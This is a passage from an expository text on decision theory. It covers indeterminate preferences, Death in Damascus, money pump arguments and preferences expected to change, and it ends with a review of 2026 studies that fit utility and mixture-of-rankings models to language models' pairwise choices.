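Even if rationality requires exact attitudes, it may not determine which ones. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large flat near the countryside with a long one. She picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is correct and that she should therefore settle on a consistent ranking. It doesn't follow that she should rank one particular flat above the other.

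Thoma finds three sources of this kind of indeterminacy.

- Desires can be vague. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may see no difference in taste between neighbours in a long series that differ by one ornate door handle at a time, yet clearly prefer the last to the first. A transitive ranking has to draw a line somewhere, and nothing in her desire says where.
- She may have no settled way to weigh one desire against another. If flats in one building come in every size, she may be sure that the largest is better than a flat elsewhere without there being any exact size at which this becomes true.
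- Her attitude to risk may be unsettled. Someone with Allais's preferences can become consistent by changing either choice. One change would make her more cautious and the other less so, and there may be no fact about which is closer to what she wants.

Economists who study welfare often try to "purify" inconsistent choices by estimating the consistent preferences a person would have if she made no mistakes. Thoma argues that this is futile when the person's attitudes are indeterminate, because there is nothing definite to estimate. The economist then has to fill the gap, usually with the economist's own values. For example, advocates of nudging assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and in Thoma's view, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction for probability weighting and loss aversion makes people neutral about risk. An adviser can avoid this by leaving some options unranked,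 as Bernheim and Rangel do, or can openly appeal to health or some other value that doesn't come from the person's preferences.

Thoma describes two ways an agent with vague desires can become precise enough to act. She can refine her desires until they settle the choice, or keep them vague and adopt an arbitrary ranking to act on. The second way makes her choices consistent, but there is still no fact about which flat is better for her. A designer can use the arbitrary ranking as long as nobody later mistakes it for evidence of what the agent wants. This mistake is a real risk because an arbitrary ranking looks the same from the outside as one the agent cares about.

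### Death in Damascus

Sometimes an option looks worse the more likely the agent is to choose it. In an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, but Death has predicted where he would go and is waiting for him there.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and travelling to Aleppo is worth −1. Let q be the traveller's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose he also assigns probability q to Death being there. Going is then worth 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q, and staying is worth 10q.

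| Credence that he will go (q) | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | −1 |

He should go if he is sure he will stay, and stay if he is sure he will go. The two options tie at q = 0.45.

The instability arises in causal decision theory, which has the agent weigh outcomes by its current credences about things its choice can't affect, such as where Death already is. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by weighing each outcome by its probability given the act. Death will almost certainly be wherever the traveller ends up, so staying is worth about 0 and going about −1, and he stays. Supporters of causal decision theory think this reasoning confuses a sign of where Death is with a way of avoiding him.

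Brian Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* treats deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent judges which option looks better given its present inclinations, leans a little further towards it, and then re-evaluates the options, because its new inclination is new evidence. Suppose the traveller starts with q = 0.9 and changes q by 0.02 for each unit of difference in value between the options. At that point staying is worth 9 and going is worth 0, so q drops by 0.18 to 0.72. It then falls to 0.61, 0.55 and 0.51, and eventually settles at 0.45.

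If the steps are too large, the traveller may never settle. If he changed q by 0.1 for each unit, he would go from 0.9 to 0, back to 0.9, and so on for ever. Small steps avoid this but take longer, and a traveller who has to leave before he has finished will act on inclinations that haven't settled.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think deliberation should end in an equilibrium like q = 0.45, but they disagree about what follows. For Arntzenius, a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee that it will regret its decision. The traveller can foresee regret if he becomes certain of either city, so he should end his deliberation undecided, with a credence of 0.45 that he will go. Arntzenius thinks this credence is what decision theory has to offer in such a case. Joyce argues that an agent should act only after considering all the evidence it can easily get, including its own inclinations.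 Once the traveller has done this, both cities have the same expected utility, so he may pick either.

The obvious objection is that an equilibrium settles how confident the traveller should be that he will go to Aleppo (45 per cent), but not whether he should go. Joyce's answer at least permits an act. But if the traveller picks Damascus, then as soon as he notices that he is staying, q falls towards 0 and going is worth almost 9 again. Joyce can reply that the traveller chose on the best evidence he had beforehand, and that reopening the choice would only start the same deliberation again. This is reasonable, but it means that the choice is stable only because the traveller stops thinking about it.

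An inclination of 0.45 is also different from a coin that comes up Aleppo 45 per cent of the time. If Death can predict the act itself, the traveller dies whichever city he picks, so he can't get the expected utility of 4.5 that he calculated. He does better if he tosses a coin and Death knows its bias but can't foresee how it will land. If the coin sends him to Aleppo with probability q, and Death goes there with the same probability, the traveller survives with probability 2q(1 − q) and his expected utility is 20q(1 − q) − q. This is 4.5 at q = 0.45 and reaches its maximum of about 4.51 at q = 0.475. A random device would therefore be well worth having, but its best bias is slightly higher than the 0.45 at which his inclinations are in equilibrium.

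In other work, Weirich proposes that an agent should look for an act instead of an equilibrium of inclinations. An option supports itself if an agent certain to take it would have no reason to switch. Neither city passes this test, so Weirich weakens it. A reason to switch counts against an option only if following such reasons would eventually lead the agent to a stopping point. The traveller has a reason to switch from Damascus to Aleppo, then a reason to switch back, and so on without end. Neither reason counts, so the traveller may choose either city.

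This standard always leaves the traveller with something he may do, and he can apply it without calculating q. But it treats the two cities alike, although Aleppo costs more. A natural way to break the tie is to compare how much he would gain by switching. If he were certain he would stay, he would gain 9 by switching, and if he were certain he would go, he would gain 11. On that comparison he should stay in Damascus, which Jeffrey's theory also recommends.

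### Matching the rule to the problem

In the table, n is the number of options.

| Source of the instability | Rule | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, with only their direction known | Discard obviously worse options, then pick from the top cycle | Compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs and follow the chains of preference |
| Cyclic preferences, with margins that measure something relevant | Maximal lottery | Estimate the rate for every pair and solve one linear program, or run the urn for many rounds |
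| A range of credences or values | Maximality | Compare every pair at the extreme points of the range |
| A range of credences or values | E-admissibility | Solve one linear program per option if linear constraints describe the range |
| A range of credences, or of values on a common scale | Maximin, preferably among E-admissible options | Find each option's lowest expected utility at the extreme points |
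| Vague or unweighed desires | Adopt one consistent ranking and record that it is arbitrary | Construct the ranking once and store it |
| A choice that is evidence against itself | Deliberate to an equilibrium, then pick | Recalculate every option's value after each small change of inclination |
| A choice that is evidence against itself | Weirich's weaker self-support | Follow the reasons to switch from each option until they stop or repeat |

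## Avoiding losses over a series of choices

An agent can make a series of choices that are each acceptable and still end up worse off. Elga's agent gave up a certain $5 by refusing two bets in turn. In a money pump, someone arranges the choices to cause such a loss.

### How acceptable trades add up to a loss

Suppose an agent always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap its A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, $3 poorer.

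The agent with choice rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 loses more slowly. If it accepts each swap independently at these rates despite the fee, it completes a round 29.4 per cent of the time. A trader who repeats each refused offer until the agent accepts will need about 4.5 offers per round and collect 3 in fees. Unstable preferences are enough to cause a loss even without a cycle. This agent picks A over C 40 per cent of the time, so a trader could swap the agent's A for C and then swap C back for A, collecting 2 in fees for about every four offers.

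Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose someone can't rank a job at a law firm against a job at a school, and a £500 signing bonus from the law firm doesn't help her decide. She has the law firm's offer with the bonus, but she could swap it for the school job, and later swap the school job for the law firm's offer without the bonus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her £500. Her preferences also allow her to refuse either swap. If she tosses a coin each time, she loses the bonus a quarter of the time.

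Differences too small to notice can have a similar effect. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. A café could therefore charge her a penny for each of three swaps, from one lump to three, from three to two, and from two back to one. If she cared only about taste, like Luce's coffee drinker, she might refuse some of these swaps.

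### What a money pump assumes

The simple money pump works only if someone offers the trades in the right order and the agent neither foresees the later offers nor remembers the earlier ones. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could avoid the loss by considering the whole series of trades before accepting any.

The trader is the easiest of these assumptions to drop. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats an example from Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person will waste money on taxis even if nobody is trying to exploit them.

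The assumption about foresight matters more. Gustafsson agrees that the simple version is unconvincing, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational. The trader who profited from the small memory of Wilson's agent had this advantage. A convincing argument has to show that an agent loses even if it knows every offer in advance.

### Three policies on the same trades

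An agent that chooses afresh treats each offer as if it were the only one. An agent that uses backward induction works out what it would do at the last offer, then uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else.

An agent that uses backward induction avoids the simple money pump. It predicts that if it ever held B, it would pay to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A again, 3 poorer than when it started, and it would rather stop at C. So it pays 1 for C, which it prefers to A, and refuses to swap C for B.

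But a trader can exploit this foresight. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent again holds A. The trader offers to go away for a payment of 1. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a free trade of A for B, and if the agent refuses that, a free trade of A for C. The agent predicts that it would accept C at the last offer. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, so it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A minus 1, so the agent pays 1 to keep the A it already had.

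| Policy | Three swaps at 1 each | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing afresh | A, 3 poorer | C, nothing paid |
| Backward induction | C, 1 poorer | A, 1 poorer |
| Holding to a sensible plan | A, B or C, never A at a loss | A, B or C, nothing paid |

Choosing afresh does better than backward induction in the second case. The agent has A and sees no reason to pay for it. It refuses B and then gets C for free. So for an agent with cyclic preferences, foresight sometimes causes losses instead of preventing them.

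In an earlier pump, from *Money Pump with Foresight*, a trader repeats refused offers, up to three offers in all, and an agent that uses backward induction accepts all three swaps. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption by using a series that ends as soon as the agent makes the choice backward induction recommends.

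In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent can't reach the last offer without having made a mistake. Suppose it did. It would then take C, so it should have taken B at the second offer, and refusing B was a mistake after all. By the same reasoning, it can't reach the second offer without a mistake either, so it has to pay at the first.

A resolute agent can avoid paying, but only if it keeps to its plan. An agent that plans to make two swaps and stop at B will still lose money if it reconsiders at B, because it prefers A to B. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money pumps.

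- If the agent refuses C while still preferring it, it acts against its own preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational.
- If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticises.
- If adopting the plan made it unable to accept C, it had an extra option, that of binding itself, which the original problem didn't include. A trader could also make that option expensive.
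- If the agent cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, it is letting a past decision influence it after the reasons for that decision have gone.

The second and third objections shouldn't worry a designer much, because changing an agent's preferences and limiting its later options are both practical ways to prevent a loss. If an agent gives up 0.2 by limiting its later options and avoids a loss of 1, it should limit them.

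### Remembering what one turned down

A simpler policy, which needs some memory but no foresight, is for the agent never to take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The job seeker may still swap the law firm's offer for the school's, but she must then refuse the law firm's offer without the bonus, because she had already given up the same offer with the bonus.

If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, it can always follow this rule. Suppose nothing it has turned down is better than what it now holds. If a new offer is better than what it holds, the agent can accept, because anything better than the new offer would also be better than what it holds, and it has turned down nothing like that. If the new offer isn't better, it can refuse and keep what it has.

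The agent has to remember only the best options it has turned down. Once the job seeker has stored the law firm's offer with the bonus, she doesn't need to store the one without. If there are a thousand options, each takes ten bits to store. One memory slot may not be enough. A recruiter could move her from the law firm with the bonus to the school, then to a museum job that she can't rank against either, and then to the law firm without the bonus. If she remembered only the school job, she would accept that last offer. In the worst case, she needs a slot for every option in the largest group of turned-down options that she can't rank against each other.

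The rule works less well with cyclic preferences. When the trader offers the three swaps, the agent trades A for C, then refuses to trade C for B because B is worse than A, which it gave up. But if the trader offers B again, the agent would break the rule either by accepting B, which is worse than A, or by keeping C, which is worse than the B it has just refused.

### Does a loss show that the agent is irrational?

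Gustafsson thinks that if an agent's preferences would force it, in some possible situation, to pay for what it could keep for free, those preferences are irrational in every situation. They are irrational even if the agent never meets a trader, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) denies that the loss shows irrationality. He argues that an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment. A whole series of choices isn't one of those options, so nobody can criticise the series as irrational. Gustafsson can reply that he is criticising the preferences, which the agent has at every moment. But his argument assumes something is wrong with following a plan that leads to a loss, and Hedden rejects that way of judging an agent. *Money Pump with Foresight* also questions whether exploitability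 proves irrationality, partly because the exploiter has to be so persistent.

Money pump arguments might also prove too much. Suppose a trader makes an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent £1. If the agent ever refuses, it keeps its winnings, but if it accepts every offer, it must return them all and pay a fee. An agent that prefers more money to less, and chooses afresh each time, will lose. Gustafsson replies that backward induction can't require the agent to accept every offer, because the agent would then foresee the loss and refuse the first one. That seems right, but it means an agent can lose because of its policy even when its preferences are faultless.

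A bounded agent also has to consider how much computation consistency takes. With 100 options, it would have to check 161,700 groups of three to find every three-option cycle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which defends the standard theory, accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. If an agent meets a money pump once in every 1,000 choices and loses 3 each time, its average loss is 0.003 per choice, and a consistency check that uses more than 0.003 worth of computation per choice is a waste. Camara's results suggest that insisting on consistency can lose an agent far more than this. The average loss rises if a trader discovers the cycle and keeps exploiting it. The agent could guard against that with little computation by keeping a short list of the options it has paid to give up and refusing to pay to get them back.

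For a bounded agent, it seems better to weigh the loss against the effort of avoiding it than to treat it as proof of irrationality. Gustafsson's argument may still be right about an agent that can be consistent without effort.

### Must preferences be complete?

The job seeker's loss doesn't establish that she should be able to rank the two jobs, because she could have avoided it without ranking them. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to lose. The agent holds A and can't rank it against B, and small fees don't change this. It knows that the trader will make up to four offers, and that the first one it accepts ends the series:

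1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Pay 2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay 1.

At the last offer, the agent might keep A or take B with the fee, since it prefers neither. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore leave it with B and a fee, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B, so a cautious agent would take B. At the second offer, it would then choose between B and paying 2 to keep A. It can't rank these, so it might do either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead it to pay 2, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to paying 1. So it pays 1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free.

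The rule about options already turned down also blocks this money pump. An agent that had refused B wouldn't then take B with a fee, and an agent that had refused to pay 1 wouldn't then pay 2. The agent can safely refuse the first offer because it will end up with A or B and pay nothing.

Gustafsson objects that options an agent turned down earlier shouldn't influence its present choice, because they are no longer available. At the fourth offer the agent has no preference for A over B with a fee, and he sees nothing irrational in taking B with the fee. But the agent also has no reason to object to keeping A. The rule never makes an agent with transitive preferences act against them, so its only drawback is the memory it needs, which seems a good enough answer for anyone designing an agent.

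John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a different reason to complete them, namely that they would gain by it. They compare such an agent to a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. Suppose a committee has two members who both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. To use illustrative numbers, say that on half of all days the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. If it does, there is an even chance that it can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. On the other days, it has anchovy and can swap it for mushroom.

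| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any swap that a member dislikes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Agree to treat mushroom and anchovy as equally good | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Under the agreement, the committee always accepts anchovy when it might lead to pepperoni, and tosses a coin on days when it starts with anchovy. Both members are better off, because they get pepperoni instead of mushroom on a quarter of days. The agreement also gives the committee a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts like this.

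Elliott Thornley replies that the committee loses out because of its veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. If it foresees the offer of pepperoni, it can follow the same plan without deciding that mushroom and anchovy are equally good. If someone then added a penny to the mushroom pizza, a committee that considered the two equally good would have to take the penny, while one that couldn't rank them would not have to. If the committee doesn't foresee the offer, it never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who foresaw the offer might complete the committee's preferences for it, but Thornley points out that this is a weaker conclusion.

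Completing the preferences also helps only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose in half the cases choosing B leads to an offer of an improved A, and in the other half choosing A leads to an offer of an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small examples hide this. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery and comparing it with the alternatives. Sami Petersen has since formally stated a rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proved that it keeps them from following a plan when they could have followed a better one.

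These replies show that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, but not that its preferences will stay incomplete. Once the job seeker has turned down the law firm with the bonus in favor of the school, she will choose the school over the law firm without the bonus for as long as she remembers that choice. If she never forgets, her choices may come to look increasingly like those of someone with a complete ranking. Thornley also accepts that an agent may have no reason to resist completing its preferences, because filling a gap doesn't make it do anything it now disprefers.

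### Disorderly preferences and the desire for stability

Some philosophers defend cyclic preferences as well as incomplete ones. In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle, a man wears a device that causes him pain, and he receives money each time he raises the setting. He can hardly feel the difference between one of the thousand or so settings and the next, so he always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings. But he would rather be at the first setting, with no money and no pain, than at the last, rich but in agony. If he makes each choice separately, he ends up at the last setting.

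Chrisoula Andreou thinks this man's preferences may be rational, but that he should sometimes act against them. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that, for Andreou, people also put options into categories such as "good" and "terrible", and a series of choices shouldn't leave someone in a lower category than they could have reached. No single step takes the man from good to terrible, because the boundary is vague, but the series as a whole does. He therefore has to stop somewhere in the good range, even though he will prefer the next setting up.

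Thoma replies that the man's preferences alone can support the same advice if he applies them to the whole series. Option X covers option Y if he prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything he prefers Y to. A setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money plausibly covers the last setting. In a money pump, A without the fee covers A with the fee. A rule against ending up with a covered option therefore excludes both bad outcomes. At least one option is always uncovered, so the man can follow the rule just by choosing an uncovered setting in advance and remembering it, which takes about ten bits of memory.

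But Thoma doesn't think preferences are the final standard. They summarise what someone cares about in each option, such as pain and money, and the summary can be wrong. Someone could mistakenly prefer A with a fee to A, and paying the fee would still be a mistake. Similarly, someone might put an option in the wrong one of Andreou's categories.

This distinction is central to *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017), which argues that the axioms bind only agents who want stable dispositions to choose. If preferences between outcomes were the standard, a money pump couldn't show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The loss is bad because it frustrates a more basic desire, such as the desire for money, but an agent can satisfy that desire without giving up its cyclic preferences. It can act against them at the crucial moment, or change them briefly and then change them back. Only an agent that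 wants to choose in the same way at different times and in different contexts has a reason to avoid these remedies, so only that agent has to make its preferences acyclic. Thoma reaches a similar conclusion about the independence axiom.

An agent that escapes each money pump by briefly changing its preferences may never lose anything, but nobody could rely on it. This is a good reason for a designer to want acyclic preferences in an agent that other people have to predict.

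### Preferences that the agent expects to change

The agents so far have kept the same preferences throughout the series. Now suppose a woman prefers living in the city but expects to prefer the country next year. She could sign a short lease in the city, which would let her leave next year, but moving then would cost her 2. She could sign a long lease, which costs 1 more and which she couldn't break. Or she could move to the country now. The table gives illustrative values by her past, present and later preferences, and ignores the first year.

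| Course of action | Past | Present | Later | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lease, then move | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.1 |
| Long lease in the city | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Move to the country now | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6.1 |

If she chooses afresh each time, she takes the short lease and then moves. This is a clear mistake, because moving at once would have been better by her past, present and later preferences. Foresight rules it out, but doesn't determine which of the other two options she should take.

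She should bind herself with the long lease if she goes by her present preferences. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends this approach because he thinks a rational agent maximises expected utility by its current credences and utilities. Her present preferences may already include some concern for what she will want later, and counting her later preferences separately would then count them twice. Still, binding herself leaves her later self with something worth 2 instead of 9. Binding herself would be easier to defend if she expected an addiction than if she expected only a change in her tastes.

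Someone who prefers the city but expects to prefer the country later could defer to her later preferences and move to the country now. This works if her preferences will change wherever she lives. But if living in either place would make her love it, she will later prefer whichever she chose. She could instead ask which preferences she would prefer to have, as Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested, but her answer may change too.

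In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and says she should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. The last column of the table gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.5 and her later self 0.4. Moving now scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.1, so she should move.

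The result depends heavily on the weights. If her past self keeps its weight of 0.1, the long lease is the best choice when her present self's weight is above 0.63. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories and values, but he thinks rationality places few strict limits on the weights.

Another objection is that averaging, like maximin, requires the selves' utilities to share a common scale. She may also not remember how strong her past preferences were, and it is unclear why she should satisfy preferences she no longer has. Pettigrew answers that she owes her past self something because she benefits from sacrifices it made.

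Weighting can also bring back the instability it was meant to remove. Suppose she always gives her present self a weight of 0.7. This year the long lease scores 5.8 and moving now scores 5.1, so she signs. Next year the 0.7 will go to what is now her later self, and she will wish she had moved. She could prevent this by giving each year's self a weight that doesn't change as time passes, but she would then have to keep to those weights next year, when she may no longer agree with them.

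## Fitting a preference model to a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language model asked to choose between two outcomes usually names one, so its choices can be analysed much like a person's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claimed in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the more capable a language model is, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with a single utility for each outcome. Five studies from 2026 test that claim in different ways.

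### One utility for each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new particle. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair ten times in each order. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used only about 9,000, choosing later pairs based on earlier answers.

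They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x), and the probability of picking x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To test the fit, they set some pairs aside and counted how often the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the language model picked more often. For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the predictions were right for 92.0 per cent of these pairs. For a simulated chooser that answered at random, they were right for 50.3 per cent.

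Across language models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that chooses by coin toss. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have coherent value systems. They then calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

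The rise in accuracy is a solid finding, but high accuracy is easier when the outcomes are very different. Almost any sensible ranking puts curing a disease above receiving a mug. It is harder to show that one ranking also fits choices between similar outcomes, and that the sizes of the utilities are meaningful.

### Collecting choices from a language model

An investigator can run that test much as she would on any other agent, by repeating each pair in different orders and wordings and keeping the answers to each version separate. For a language model, she should also do the following.

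1. Choose outcomes that include close rivals as well as obvious winners, with at least five in each group.
2. Start a new session for every question.
3. Draw new labels for every question so that a liking for one letter doesn't always favour the same outcome.
4. Vary the deployment setting, which is the task in which the choice arises, such as writing a news article.
5. Fit rival descriptions and compare their predictions on pairs and whole settings that weren't used to fit them.

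Asking each question in a new session removes the problem that Birnbaum found in the experiments on people. A language model carries nothing over between sessions, so its answers are independent, and its choice rates stay constant as long as nobody changes the model or the prompt.

The drawback is that counting whole patterns of answers, as Birnbaum recommends, adds no information beyond the rates. To test whether a ranking persists from one choice to the next, the investigator has to ask several questions in the same conversation, where earlier answers may influence later ones.

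She must also decide whether the language model may reason before it answers. An immediate answer is simpler to analyze, but users often let language models write several paragraphs first.

### Why a one-token choice is a logit model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. If u(A) and u(B) are the logits of the labels "A" and "B", the odds of answering "A" instead of "B" are

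P(A) / P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B)) / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the logit model economists use for human choices. Adding an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to each logit and picking the highest total gives the same probabilities. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from her choices, but anyone can read the logits of a language model whose internal workings are public.

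The formula describes how the program draws a token, but it doesn't show that the language model has stable preferences. The model computes new logits for every prompt, and for any probabilities between 0 and 1, some set of logits produces them. Suppose a language model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, 70 per cent of the time each. The gap between the two logits is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in each prompt, and each choice fits the formula perfectly. If X, Y and Z had fixed utilities, the three gaps would add up to zero, but they add up to about 2.54, so the choices don't reflect stable preferences.

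Buchanan and Foster had 12 language models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Eleven of the 12 were consistent in more than 95 per cent of the triples that tested transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 86 per cent. All were averse to risk, but the most averse penalised it nearly four times as heavily as the least averse.

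The language models did worse when only irrelevant features changed. Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios and scored their choices on a scale where 0 meant always picking the same label and 1 meant picking each label equally often. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. A bias toward one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a close choice. The researchers removed the bias by combining both orders before they tested transitivity.

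Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed the odds between them. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had the lowest score on this test, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. The practical effect is smaller than that factor suggests, because a drop in the odds from 1,000 to 1 to 67 to 1 hardly affects what the model picks. The scores are also higher for models that respond weakly to everything. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did best on both tests of irrelevant features, but its choices also depended least on return.

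### Can one ranking with random errors explain the choices?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each question and showed each pair in both orders.

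They measured how far, on average, the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate of picking X over Z to be at least as high as the larger of the rates for X over Y and Y over Z. They compared this shortfall with what sampling error alone would produce if each rate depended only on the gap between the two items' average scores. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and remained so when they analysed each wording and order separately. The excess over sampling error typically ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

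Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. The large shortfalls support this, but the small ones deserve less weight. The test substitutes average win rates for utilities, which the researchers justify only when the items' utilities are close together. Their published algorithm also labels each pair of items with two random letters and keeps those letters for every repetition. If a language model tended to choose some letters over others, each pair would have its own fixed bias, which would look like intransitivity. The researchers did not repeat the test with the same two labels for every pair.

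The result also doesn't refute the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that version lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent picks X over Y 63 per cent of the time, Y over Z 92 per cent, and X over Z only 74 per cent. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though each outcome has a single mean utility.

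This version cannot produce a majority cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for majority cycles. They asked five language models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of examples, from the most to the least severe, and presented each in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They switched off reasoning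 and read the probabilities from the first token, so the rates contain no sampling error.

A single majority ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a ranking in about 0.24 per cent of sets, so the answers have some structure. In the other 24 sets, the majority choices contained a cycle, which rules out a single utility per principle even with unequal noise. Only eight sets followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

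A bias towards one position could cause such cycles by itself. Suppose X, Y and Z have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the option shown first gets a bonus of 0.8. If each pair is shown in alphabetical order, X beats Y by 0.3, Y beats Z by 0.3, and Z beats X by 0.2. If the order is reversed, Z beats both Y and X, and Y beats X, so the cycle disappears.

Order strongly affected the data. Reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of examples, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

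When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each language model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. They call this ranking an artefact of averaging. That description is fair for averaging over sets of examples, since different examples are different options, but averaging over the two orders may be the right way to correct a bias towards one position. Averaging the two orders within each set of examples and testing again would show how many of the 24 failures this bias explains. A constant bias could not explain Chawla and colleagues' main result, however, because they had already combined both orders.

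### Does a mixture of rankings do better?

Chawla and colleagues think language models have several rankings because the models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values. In the mixture they fitted, each choice follows one of up to five sets of utilities, drawn with fixed probabilities, or sometimes a coin toss. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice rates for the hidden pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single set of utilities, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. Biases towards particular letters couldn't explain these gains, because their effects on a hidden pair would be unpredictable.

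The mixture doesn't account for every violation. For Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, it reduced to a single ranking that favors protecting children and pregnant women, even though the model's choices had failed the test for a single ranking. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the same dilemmas, the mixture used almost all of the five rankings available. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five, so the exact number is unreliable.

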